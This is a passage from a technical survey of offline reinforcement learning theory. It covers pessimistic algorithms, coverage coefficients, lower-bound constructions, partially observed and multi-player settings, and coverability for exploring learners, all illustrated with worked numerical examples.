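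Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism only to the return from the start of the episode. For each policy π, the learner keeps all the functions in F whose estimated squared Bellman error on the log is below a threshold. With high probability, the true value function Q^π is among them. The lowest return these functions give for π is therefore a lower bound on J(π), and the learner picks the policy with the highest lower bound. For the long-short policy, every slope gives a return of zero, so there is no penalty.

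The theorem has the same form as the guarantee for all-policy coverage:

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1−γ) · √(C · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n)

But C is now the concentrability coefficient of π_c alone. In an example with returns between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, ε = δ = 0.05, a million functions and a million policies, C might be 1.001 for the best policy and 1,000 for the worst. With a constant of 1, the formula then gives 1.2 million records when π_c is the best policy, whereas the all-policy version uses the worst policy's C and gives 1.2 billion.

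The assumptions on F are also weaker. F must contain Q^π for every candidate policy, so that the set always contains the true function and the lower bound is valid. Bellman completeness matters only for π_c, because only its lower bound has to be close to the true value. In linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues also improve on the sample complexity of an earlier method with pointwise penalties by a factor on the order of the number of features.

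Comparing the lower bounds of all candidate policies is impractical, so the paper also gives an iterative method. It finds the function in the set that gives the current policy the lowest return, raises the probability of actions to which this function assigns high values, and repeats. This again requires assuming completeness for every policy the method might produce. With linear functions, finding the lowest-return function is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently.

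The guarantees are harder to preserve with neural networks. The search requires simultaneous minimisation and maximisation, which is difficult to tune. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions use ordinary value updates instead, which invalidates the guarantee. Programmers who prefer pointwise penalties often treat the network's last layer as a set of fixed features, which also invalidates the guarantee.

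Another common shortcut penalises the logarithm of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. This only weakly limits the importance-sampling weights of whole episodes. An episode that is 1,048,576 times as likely under the new policy adds 13.9 to the penalty.

### Pessimism about the environment

Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun developed a model-based version, in which the learner works with a class of candidate transition rules instead of value functions. As Jiang and Xie describe it, the learner keeps every rule that makes the recorded transitions nearly as likely as the best-fitting rule does. It then calculates each policy's return under the remaining rule that is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest such return.

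The guarantee is similar to that of Xie and colleagues, with the number of candidate transition rules in place of |F|. It does not depend on the number of policies, because the fit of a transition rule does not depend on the policy. The class has to contain the true transition rule, which is a strong requirement because the rule has to describe every feature of the next state, including those that do not affect rewards. The learner needs no separate completeness assumption, because if a candidate rule predicts the next state well, the value function calculated from it has a small Bellman error.

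### Exact rates for small state spaces

When a learner can keep a separate estimate for each state and action, researchers know almost exactly how the required number of records grows. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues gives a sample complexity of

S · C / ((1−γ)^5 · ε²)

up to constants and logarithms. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowered the power of 1/(1−γ) from five to three and proved that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. For episodes with a fixed horizon and transition rules that may change from step to step, the corresponding rate is H^4 · S · C / ε².

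One factor of 1/(1−γ) in the improvement comes from reusing the whole dataset in every round, where the earlier analysis used fresh data each time. The other comes from a penalty based on how much the value of the next state varies, where a simpler penalty uses the full range of possible values. For example, if the next state is worth either 4.9 or 5.1 with equal probability, and values can range from 0 to 10, the standard deviation is 0.1, a hundredth of the range, and the main part of the penalty shrinks accordingly. The learner can only calculate the variation in the records it has, so the penalty includes a second term for outcomes that may be missing from them.

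*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) shows how the two influences combine. In the main term of the loss, each pair contributes in proportion to

d^π*(s,a) / √μ(s,a)

times the standard deviation of the reward plus the next value. In the trading-day log, the first factor is 1.41 for holding on a calm day and 0.028 for cutting in a crash. If outcomes vary equally on both kinds of day, crashes account for 2% of the total.

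At the optimal rate, the number of records needed grows linearly with the number of states and does not depend explicitly on the number of actions. The environment has about S² · |A| transition probabilities, so with enough states, a learner can find a good policy from a log that is far too small to estimate them all. Li and colleagues' result also holds at every level of accuracy. An earlier algorithm for a fixed horizon reached the optimal rate only after about H^9 · S · C records, or a billion times S · C when H is ten steps.

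The constants are much less precise than the rates. For S = 100, C = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, which is 2% of the largest possible return, the formula with a constant of 1 gives 5 million records. With the paper's explicit constants, which Li and colleagues call conservative, the formula guarantees success only with about 15 trillion records, before multiplying by a logarithmic factor. Their lower bound rules out success only below about 200 records. These formulas are useful for comparing problems, but not for deciding whether a particular log is long enough.

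### Clipping the density ratio

Li and colleagues state their result with a refined coefficient, which caps the target policy's occupancy at 1/S:

C_clipped = largest min{d^π*(s,a), 1/S} / μ(s,a)

Clipping changes nothing for pairs that the policy visits less often than 1/S. The data must still contain them in proportion to the policy's visits. Each pair that the policy visits more often must make up at least 1/(S · C_clipped) of the data, and this minimum stays the same even if the policy spends nearly all its time there.

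Suppose there are 100 states and the optimal policy spends half its steps in one of them. The log contains only the optimal action in each state, and each state has 1% of the records. The ordinary coefficient is 0.5/0.01 = 50, but the clipped one is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so clipping reduces the estimate of the required sample size by a factor of 50. The smaller estimate is correct because each logged state-action pair has n/100 of the n records. The estimates for all the pairs are therefore about equally precise, and their average precision is the same however the policy divides its time among the states.

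In the trading-day log, S = 2 and the cap is 0.5. The ratio for holding on a calm day falls from 2 to 1.0004, but the ratio for cutting in a crash stays at 2, so the rare state now determines the coefficient.

The clipped coefficient can fall below 1, to about 1/S. This requires a policy that spends almost all its time in a few states and a log that contains the other states much more often than the policy visits them. With 100 states, for example, the policy might visit each of 99 states on one step in a million, while each of those states makes up one record in 10,000. Li and colleagues warn that real data are often less favourable.

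### Weaker assumptions and faster rates

Single-policy coverage still requires assumptions about the function class. Wenhao Zhan and colleagues showed in 2022 that two realizability assumptions are enough. One class has to contain a value function and another the density ratio of a near-optimal policy, and neither has to satisfy completeness. However, the sample complexity is of order 1/ε^6 instead of 1/ε², so halving ε takes 64 times as much data instead of four times as much.

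*Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (Miyaguchi, 2024) adds that the assumptions are hard to interpret because they concern a policy that changes with the sample size and has no explicit description. Other researchers recovered the 1/ε² rate by assuming a minimum gap between the values of the best and second-best actions in every state. Their bounds grow with the inverse square of that gap, so a gap of 0.01 multiplies the number of samples required by 10,000, and the bounds become infinite if two actions tie for best in even one state.

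Other results add KL regularisation to the objective, which subtracts (1/η) · ln(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) from the reward at each step. Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* that the number of episodes a simple form of Q-learning needs for this objective grows only as 1/ε. Other work from 2026 gives similar rates for bandits and two-player games. The regularised objective has a single smooth peak, near which a small error in the policy lowers the objective by only about the square of that error.

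Hao and colleagues obtain the fast rate even without pessimism, but their bound then contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)). For η = 1 and ten steps, this is about 6 × 10^47. Adding pessimism removes it and leaves a bound of order

η · H^7 · S · |A| · C / ε

Here C refers to the best policy for the regularised objective. This policy gives some probability to every action that the reference policy might take, so the log has to cover all of these actions in the states that the best policy visits.

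The fast rate also applies only to the regularised objective. If the reference policy picks actions uniformly, the penalty can lower the return of the ordinary optimal policy by as much as H · ln|A|/η. Keeping this loss below ε requires η to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and the bound then grows as 1/ε² again.

### When the data cover no good policy

If the log does not cover the optimal policy, the theorems still apply with another comparison policy. Suppose the optimal policy has a return of 0.90 but needs an action that the log lacks. A second policy has a return of 0.85 and C = 200, and a third has a return of 0.80 and C = 2. With 2.45 million records and the same figures as before, the error bound of Xie and colleagues is 0.50 for the second policy and 0.05 for the third. The third gives the better guarantee, a return of at least 0.75. With 245 million records, the bounds fall to 0.05 and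 0.005, so the second policy gives the better guarantee, a return of at least 0.80. The learner does not need to know C for any of these policies.

Data that cover a policy only partly can still support a guarantee. For low-rank environments, Audrey Huang, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang proposed in 2023 to clip a policy's occupancy at a fixed multiple of the data distribution and discard the rest. Suppose the multiple is 10, and a policy spends 30% of its steps on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data. The learner then counts 10 percentage points and assigns zero reward to the other 20, both at that pair and afterwards. Because rewards are never negative in this setting, the clipped return is a lower bound on the true return, and the learner can compete with the policy whose clipped return is highest.

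Miyaguchi accounts for missing coverage by judging a policy on its worst-case value, which is its lowest return in any environment that would produce exactly the same data distribution. There are many such environments, differing only in states and actions that never occur in the data. Miyaguchi proves that the worst-case value equals the policy's return in a truncated environment, where every action outside the support of the data leads to a dead end with no further reward. This value is at most the ordinary expected return, and equals it if the policy stays within the support.

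For example, suppose a policy earns 0.5 per step with γ = 0.9, for a total return of 5, but has a 1% chance at each step of taking an action that never occurs in the data. Its worst-case value is 4.54, or 4.995 if the chance is one in 10,000. The worst case applies to what happens after an unseen action, but the value is still an average over episodes, so a rare unseen action hardly lowers it.

The resulting guarantee needs no coverage assumption, and its sample complexity grows as 1/ε². The sample complexity also grows with the square of a coefficient, the largest density ratio over states that any policy in the class reaches in the truncated environment. With finitely many states, this coefficient is always finite, but it can be very large. If a state makes up one record in a million and some policy spends half its time there, the coefficient is at least 500,000 and its square is at least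 250 billion. Miyaguchi also derives versions with smaller coefficients that do not take the maximum over the whole class.

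## Proofs that coverage alone is not enough

The guarantees so far combine a coverage condition with assumptions about the function class, of which Bellman completeness is usually the hardest to justify. In 2019, Chen and Jiang observed that every finite-sample analysis based on concentrability needed more than realizability. They conjectured that a bounded C and a class F that contains the true value function would not be enough to learn from a reasonable number of records. They also thought existing proof techniques could not settle the question.

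A proof that coverage alone is not enough needs at least two environments that satisfy the assumptions, produce almost the same data, and require different answers. No algorithm can then be right in both, however much computing time it has.

### Early results for linear classes

In 2020, Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved such a result for value functions that are linear in d known features. They assumed feature coverage, which here means that the average squared feature in the data is at least 1/d in every direction. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives their lower bound as (d/2)^H samples, up to a constant, where H is the number of steps. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion samples.

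Data can cover the features without covering the states. Suppose state A earns no reward and leads to state B, which earns an unknown reward at every step and leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 0.9 times as much as B, so a single feature, equal to 0.9 in A and 1 in B, can represent both values. The log contains only records from A. The average squared feature is 0.81 in the log and at most 1 under any policy, so the feature covariance coefficient is at most about 1.23. But the records from A show only that A is worth 0.9 times as much as B, which is true whatever B is worth, so even infinitely many of them would leave both values unknown.

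The density ratio at B is infinite, so this example doesn't show whether learning is possible under concentrability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the early proofs have the same problem. Feature coverage is a weaker condition than concentrability, and Andrea Zanette's more general 2021 bound uses environments in which no data distribution has a bounded C. Missing data could therefore explain why learning fails.

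### Records from states that no policy can reach

Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture with an environment in which only the first decision matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of "planted" intermediate states. From there, the episode ends up either in state X, which pays 1 at every step, or in state Y, which pays nothing. The other intermediate states lead to Y or to a state Z, but no policy can reach them. The environment belongs to one of two families:

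| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that another intermediate state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

With γ = 0.9, the wrong first action lowers the return by about 1.01, from an optimal 3.04 in family 1 and 4.05 in family 2.

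The log covers all intermediate states evenly, whether planted or not. In both families, 1/8 of the records from these states lead to X, 1/2 to Y and 3/8 to Z. The reward in Z would reveal the family, but the log has no records that start there. This does not violate concentrability, because no policy reaches Z, and C is at most 16 for all policies. The function class F does not help the learner either. The reward in Z makes planted and other intermediate states equally valuable, so F needs only two functions, one for each family, to represent the value function of every policy.

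A learner could still find the answer if action 2 led to an intermediate state in one record and another record started from that same state. The first record would show that the state is planted, and the second would show where it leads. With a billion intermediate states and 1,000 records, the chance of any repeat is below 0.1%.

The theorem holds for every S ≥ 9 and every γ between 1/2 and 1. It gives a family of environments with at most S states, two actions, two candidate functions and C ≤ 16. Any learner that uses fewer than

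c · S^(1/3)

records loses at least c′/(1−γ) in expected return in some member of the family, where c and c′ are fixed constants. S can be as large as one likes while everything else stays the same, so no sample size that depends only on C, ln|F|, the horizon and the accuracy can be sufficient.

Completeness fails in this example because the updates give different values to states that have the same value under each function in F. With γ = 0.9, updating family 1's value function in a family 2 environment gives planted states the value 4.5 and the other intermediate states 1.5. A complete class would need such a function for every possible planted group, so the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to S, and the usual guarantee would require more data as S grows.

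The difficulty arises because the log also contains records from unreachable states, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the log contained only reachable states, every intermediate record would start from a planted state, and a few dozen would be enough to estimate how often these states lead to X. An online learner could avoid the difficulty by trying action 2 a few times.

Real logs contain only states that some policy has reached. Foster and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, in which the data are a mixture of visits by actual policies. For any C ≥ 64, the number of records must be at least

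c · min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }

This rules out guarantees that are polynomial in C and the horizon, but the bound is weak at moderate horizons. With γ = 0.9, the last term is 1,024, so the bound never exceeds 1,024 · c.

### States that the learner cannot tell apart

The second construction also depends on a log that contains only the first two steps of each episode. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether complete episodes from a single behaviour policy would help, and answered this for evaluating a fixed policy π.

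In a very large state space, a learner sees most states at most once. If every function in F also gives two states the same values, the learner has no way to tell them apart and has to treat them as one. The merged state's transitions are an average of its members' transitions, weighted by how often each member appears in the data. The aggregated concentrability coefficient is the largest value of

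d̄^π(G) / μ(G)

over sets G of merged states at the same step. Here d̄^π(G) is how often π would visit G in the merged environment, and μ(G) is the share of the data at that step in which the state is in G and the action is the one π would take. Only sets with d̄^π(G) ≥ ε count.

In Jia and colleagues' example, each step has three states. Half the episodes start in state 3 and nearly all the others in state 1. The policy π always takes action 1, which leads from state 1 to state 2, from state 2 to state 3, and from state 3 back to itself. From the third step on, π is always in state 3. The behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability only 1/H². Otherwise it takes action 2, which moves half of the episodes in states 1 and 2 to state 3, so records from these two states become half as common with every step. C still grows only as H³, because π has already left these states.

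Now suppose that F cannot distinguish states 1 and 2. Most records of the merged state come from state 1, where action 1 leads to state 2, which is also part of the merged state. In the merged environment, π therefore seems to stay for a long time where the log has almost no data. As the number of steps increases from 20 to 40, C grows from about 14,000 to about 120,000, and the aggregated coefficient grows from roughly 20 million to roughly 70 trillion.

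Jia and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy to within ε can require on the order of C̄/ε records, up to logarithmic factors, where C̄ is the aggregated coefficient. They also give an algorithm that needs at most about C̄ · H^6 · log(|F|/δ)/ε^4 records. The two bounds differ in their powers of ε and H, but C̄ determines whether a polynomial number of records is enough. C̄ is never larger than the pushforward coefficient, which explains why bounding the pushforward coefficient, a stronger condition, allows learning with realizability alone.

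Complete episodes would reveal the answer in this example, because the learner could compare states two steps apart. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues insert extra steps between the original ones. At each extra step, the behaviour policy tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the current state or draw a new one from the data distribution. After 20 extra steps, the chance that it has never drawn a new state is about one in a million, so each episode consists of almost independent pieces. The learner then needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, even though C is of order H³ and F has only two functions. Few real systems have an action that replaces the state with a random draw, so complete episodes may still help in less contrived environments.

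They do help under a stronger assumption about F. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume that the value function of every policy is linear in d known features. With separate records, concentrability is still not enough in this case. With complete episodes and a known behaviour policy, a learner can evaluate any policy from about

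C^5 · H^7 · d³ / ε²

episodes, up to logarithms. Finding a good policy takes C³ in place of C^5, and the behaviour policy may be unknown. These numbers are polynomial but large. For C = 2, ten steps, ten features and an error of 5% of the largest possible return, the formula for evaluation gives 1.3 trillion episodes with a constant of 1.

### When the class describes only the best policy

The pessimistic method of Xie and colleagues needs only single-policy coverage, but F has to contain the value function of every candidate policy. Many practical algorithms estimate only Q*, the value function of the optimal policy. One of them is Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the log. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that single-policy coverage is not enough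 for algorithms that estimate only Q*, even with both realizability and Bellman completeness.

In their example, the learner first chooses between u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. Each leads through its own large group of intermediate states to a final choice between x, y and z. After the better first action, z gives a reward of 1. After the worse one, z gives 0, and one of x and y gives 1 while the other gives −2. The log contains both first actions but only z as the final action, so it covers the optimal policy with C ≤ 2.

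Under Q*, every intermediate state has value 1, because optimal play earns 1 after either first action. But the log does not show which of x and y is the good action, so the learner should choose z and has to find out which first action lets z earn a reward. There are too many intermediate states for them to recur in the log, so the learner has to rely mainly on the small difference in the first reward. For Δ = 0.01, detecting that difference takes on the order of 10,000 records. Choosing the wrong first action loses 1.01 in reward, compared with only 0.01 for confusing two arms that differ by 0.01 in an ordinary bandit.

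Extending the example, Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can need on the order of

(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

records. With complete episodes, the minimum also includes 2^H, and the bound is smaller by a factor polynomial in H.

The data in this example narrow Q* down to a few candidates, but the learner still cannot tell which policy is safe. The choice of pessimistic rule also matters. Suppose a learner must choose once between actions x and y, and two candidate functions remain. Under the first, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. Under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Methods based on Q* typically adopt the candidate whose best action is worth least, so they use the second and choose y. If the first candidate is correct, this loses 1. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case value gives x, which loses at most 0.02.

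Liu and colleagues build an algorithm on a more robust rule and show that it succeeds if there is a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, or if it is regularised towards a reference policy. With regularisation, they reduce the number of records needed from order 1/ε^4 to 1/ε². They also prove the first guarantee for Conservative Q-Learning with general function classes.

### One label for a whole episode

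All these results assume that the log shows the reward at every step. Often it shows only an overall result, such as whether a patient recovered. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that a learner can still maximise the expected sum of rewards if each episode has one label that equals this sum on average. Under realizability and completeness, it needs about

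H^4 · C / ε²

episodes, where C refers to the best policy. They also prove that the factor H^4/ε² is unavoidable, even when C ≤ 2. With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε², so the missing detail costs a factor of H, or 20 for episodes of 20 steps. A similar guarantee holds if the log shows only which of two episodes a person preferred.

Good coverage may not be enough when an episode counts as a success only if every step succeeds, and the log records only the episode's outcome. Ren and Xie prove this with a problem like a combination lock, which has H binary choices and one correct sequence. A behaviour policy that tosses a coin at each step covers the correct sequence with a state-action density ratio of only 2, but almost all of its episodes are labelled failures. A learner needs at least 2^(H−2) episodes to bring the expected loss below 1/8, or 262,144 episodes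 for 20 steps. If the log showed which steps had succeeded, a few episodes would be enough. The proof relies on successes being rare in the log, and Ren and Xie identify other objectives for which the outcomes of whole episodes remain informative.

### When part of the state is hidden

A trader sees prices but not the intentions of other traders, so the recorded observation is not a full state. Treating the entire history of observations and actions as the state restores the Markov property. However, Zhang and Jiang (2024) point out in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* that the density ratio for a history then equals its importance-sampling weight, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

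Zhang and Jiang replace the density ratio over histories with two milder conditions. Belief coverage requires the learner's beliefs, meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given the history, to vary enough across the log. Outcome coverage requires that later events in an episode help identify the current hidden state, and that the log cover the futures the new policy would produce. Under these conditions, they obtain polynomial guarantees for policies that react only to the current observation. The follow-up *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) extends this to some policies with memory, but leaves open a case in which the behaviour policy uses memory and the learner has a class of candidate environments.

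*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proved that off-policy evaluation can be intractable when the logging policy depends on history. In the proof, an agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical. At each step, it can continue in its lane or go through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. Two candidate environments differ only in which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The new policy always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4. A logged episode helps distinguish the environments only if the agent never used a gate, because a gate erases the effect of the first step.

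The log has excellent coverage by the usual standards, since the behaviour policy takes each action with probability at least 1/6 and visits each lane at least a third of the time. But the policy rarely continues at every step, so with 24 steps only about one episode in 22,400 is informative. The best possible estimator needs 143,982 logged episodes to be right 90% of the time, while seven episodes from the new policy would be enough. The number of logged episodes needed grows as (3/2)^H, where H is the number of steps.

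The difficulty can disappear if the distant past matters less. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) measures coverage in belief space and avoids the exponential ratio when the environment is smooth enough. Jajoo explains that such results do not apply to the two lanes, where the first step can determine the final reward no matter how many steps follow.

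### When other players respond

The trading-day example assumed that the trader is too small to move the market. If other players adapt to the trader's strategy, covering one good policy is no longer enough. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show this with a game in which one player picks a row to maximise the payoff and the other picks a column to minimise it:

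| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The log contains three of the four cells in equal numbers but never row 2, column 1. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is row 1, column 1. If it is 1, the equilibrium is row 2, column 2. The log covers the equilibrium with a density ratio of 3 in both cases, but the learner cannot tell from the log which case applies. Whatever pair of strategies the learner outputs, the players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

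Cui and Du prove that learning an equilibrium requires unilateral coverage, which means the data must include every situation that arises when one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. In the table, these situations are the whole row and the whole column that meet at the equilibrium. With unilateral coverage, a pessimistic algorithm succeeds with a polynomial number of records. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) defines a clipped version of the coefficient.

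This requirement describes the worst case. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that in some games the data need to cover only the opponent's most promising reply, because they already rule out the others. But if nobody in the log tried to exploit a strategy, the log may contain no evidence of how much an opponent could gain by exploiting it.

### Checking coverage in practice

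A practitioner cannot compute C from the log. Single-policy coverage usually refers to the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find and whose occupancy depends on the unknown environment. All-policy coverage requires a maximum over policies that nobody has run. Even for one known policy, the largest ratio may occur at a state-action pair missing from the log, so there is no data to estimate it from.

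Steier recommends approximate checks before deploying a learned policy. These include estimated density ratios, plots of which states the policy visits and which the data cover, and the effective sample size, which is roughly n divided by the second moment of the ratio. For linear classes, leverage scores measure how unusual a feature vector is relative to the data. If the checks fail, Steier advises reporting a range for the policy's value and postponing deployment until there is more data.

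Averages can hide a poorly covered state. The earlier policy spends 1% of its steps on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data. With 100,000 records, the effective sample size is about 50,500, but only about ten records contain that pair. Leverage scores can also miss poor coverage because they depend on the chosen features. If position size is the only feature, an ordinary position gets the same score in a crash as on a calm day.

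Coverage checks also don't test the function class. In the example with planted states, even a perfect estimate of C would be at most 16. Steier proposes a separate test for linear classes, which measures whether Bellman errors on held-out records grow with the horizon. But held-out records come from the same distribution as the rest of the log, so the test cannot detect errors in states missing from the log.

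If the predecessor who tossed a coin kept a log of 1,000 trading days, or four years, there is a 67% chance that it contains no crash. In that case, the density ratio for the policy that holds on calm days and cuts in a crash is 2 at every record of holding and 0 at every record of cutting, so the effective sample size is about 500. The log passes these checks even though it has no record of what happens in a crash.

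## Guarantees for learners that explore

An exploring learner has no fixed data distribution μ, because its data depends on the policies it tries, and it chooses those policies based on earlier data. A coverage condition for it therefore has to describe the environment instead of a dataset. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) asked what a learner gains if a dataset with good coverage could exist, even though nobody has it or knows how to collect it.

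### Coverability

The coverability coefficient is the smallest all-policy concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve:

C_cov = min over μ of the largest d_h^π(s,a) / μ_h(s,a)

The largest value is taken over all policies π in the class, all steps h and all state-action pairs (s,a). Here d_h^π(s,a) is the probability that π visits (s,a) at step h, and the data distribution μ_h may differ from step to step.

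This definition refers to ideal data, which only someone with full knowledge of the environment could design. Xie, Foster and colleagues prove that a simpler formula gives the same number. Let the reachability of a pair be the highest probability with which any policy in the class visits it at step h. Then

C_cov = max_h Σ_{s,a} max_π d_h^π(s,a)

To see why, fix a step and let Z be the sum of the reachabilities. If some data distribution keeps every ratio at or below C, then the reachability of each pair is at most C · μ_h(s,a). Since μ_h sums to 1, summing over all pairs gives Z ≤ C, so no data distribution can achieve a coefficient below Z. A distribution that gives each pair a share of the data equal to its reachability divided by Z achieves Z, because no policy visits a pair more often than its reachability, so no ratio exceeds Z.

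In the trading-day example, the calculation takes four numbers:

| State and action | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|
| Calm, hold | 0.9996 |
| Calm, cut | 0.9996 |
| Crash, hold | 0.0004 |
| Crash, cut | 0.0004 |
| Sum | 2 |

So C_cov = 2. The two crash pairs contribute 0.0008 of it, and it would still be 2 if crashes never happened. Dividing each reachability by 2 gives the ideal data, which match the predecessor's log.

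The sum is large when different policies can reach many states with high probability. In the earlier tree with two actions and 20 steps, it is 1,048,576, because each final state-action pair adds 1. A state that every policy reaches with the same small probability adds at most that probability times the number of actions.

Xie, Foster and colleagues give an example of why this is sensible. Whatever its first action, the learner reaches state y with probability 0.01 and otherwise reaches a state with no reward. State y has 100 actions, only one of which gives a reward, of 1. If the policies differ only in what they do at y, C_cov is 0.99 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.99. A learner that tries the actions at y one by one until it finds the rewarded one misses at most 99 rewards, however many episodes it plays.

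In another bandit with 100 actions, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.51, and the others do so with probability 0.50. A wrong choice again lowers the expected reward by 0.01 per episode, but C_cov is now 100. Over a million episodes, a learner can lose reward on the order of 10,000, about as much as if it had learned nothing.

### Exploring by optimism

Theorists often measure an exploring learner by its regret, the total return it loses over T episodes by not playing the best policy from the start. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

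Xie, Foster and colleagues did not need a new algorithm. They analysed GOLF, which Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu and Sobhan Miryoosefi had published in 2021. In each episode, GOLF does the following:

1. It keeps every function in F whose estimated squared Bellman error on the records so far is below a threshold β at every step.
2. Among these, it picks the function f that gives the highest return from the start.
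3. It plays the greedy policy of f for one episode and adds the new records to its data.

The error estimate relies on the same subtraction that Antos and colleagues introduced for fixed datasets, so GOLF also needs Bellman completeness. The set in step 1 resembles the one in Bellman-consistent pessimism, but the offline learner uses the lowest return in the set and GOLF uses the highest. Optimism is safe here because if f overestimates the return, its greedy policy visits the states and actions where f is wrong, and the new data raise f's estimated error.

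For total rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most of the order of

H · √(C_cov · T · log(TH|F|/δ) · log T)

Apart from logarithmic factors in T, H and δ, this is H · √(C_cov · T · log|F|). The number of states does not appear. GOLF is not given the ideal data distribution and does not search for it. For contextual bandits, where the learner sees a random situation and makes one decision, C_cov is the number of actions, and no algorithm can improve on this rate.

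Dividing by T turns the result into a guarantee for a policy drawn at random from those that GOLF played. With H = 10, C_cov = 2, a million functions, ε = δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, this guarantee requires 1.34 million episodes without the logarithms of T and H, or about 52 million with them. The central guarantee for a fixed dataset also gave 1.34 million with an effective horizon of 10, but that figure counted single records rather than episodes.

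### How the proof treats unexplored pairs

The true value function stays in the set with high probability, and when it does, the highest return predicted by any function in the set is at least the best policy's return. The regret in an episode is then at most the amount by which f overestimates its own policy's return. This overestimate equals the sum over steps of f's average Bellman error along that policy's path, by the same cancellation as in the offline proofs.

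The data collected so far establish only that f has a small squared Bellman error where earlier policies went, and the current policy may go somewhere new. In the first episodes, the density ratio between the current policy's visitation distribution and that of the earlier policies can be infinite, so the change of measure from the offline proofs fails.

The proof deals with this by giving each pair its own burn-in phase. For each step, it adds up the probabilities with which the policies so far would visit the pair. The burn-in ends when this total reaches C_cov · μ*(s,a), where μ* is the ideal data distribution. Until then, the proof assumes the maximum Bellman error of 1 at every visit. The total visit probability during burn-in is at most 2 · C_cov · μ*(s,a), since the last episode can overshoot the threshold by at most the threshold itself. Summed over all pairs, burn-in therefore contributes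 an expected Bellman error of at most 2 · C_cov per step, or 40 over all ten steps in the numerical example, regardless of the number of episodes.

After burn-in, the change of measure is valid, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the remaining regret at each step into two factors. One is the square root of the total squared Bellman error on past data, which is at most of order √(βT). The other measures how far the current policy departs from the earlier ones. If a learner keeps visiting a pair with the same probability, the ratio of the current visit probability to the accumulated total is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. These ratios add up to only 7.5 after a thousand episodes and 14.4 after a million. Weighting each pair's sum by its reachability and adding over all pairs gives C_cov · log T. Multiplying the square root of this by √(βT) and by the number of steps gives the theorem's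 bound.

The proof shows that pairs still in the burn-in phase add little to the burn-in cost on average, but it doesn't show that every pair leaves that phase. In the trading-day example, the threshold for each crash pair is 0.0004, and the two crash pairs account for at most 0.0016 of the total burn-in cost of 4.

A pair can leave the burn-in phase before the learner has ever seen it. The proof counts the probabilities of visits rather than actual visits, so a single day under a policy that would cut in a crash reaches the pair's threshold, even though a crash almost certainly did not happen that day. From then on, the data limit the squared error at that pair to about β/(0.0004 · t) after t days. With β = 20, this limit rules out nothing for the first 50,000 days, or 200 years.

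Squaring the Bellman errors also prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling, a benefit unrelated to rare states. An older algorithm, OLIVE, discards functions whose average Bellman error is too large. This avoids requiring completeness, but it allows errors to cancel. Xie, Foster and colleagues describe an environment with two steps and C_cov ≤ 6 in which every wrong function predicts a return of 7/8, while the best policy achieves 3/4. Each wrong function's errors average to zero under the policies of all the other wrong functions. OLIVE can therefore discard a function only by playing its policy, and with a million candidates this can take about a million episodes. GOLF's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

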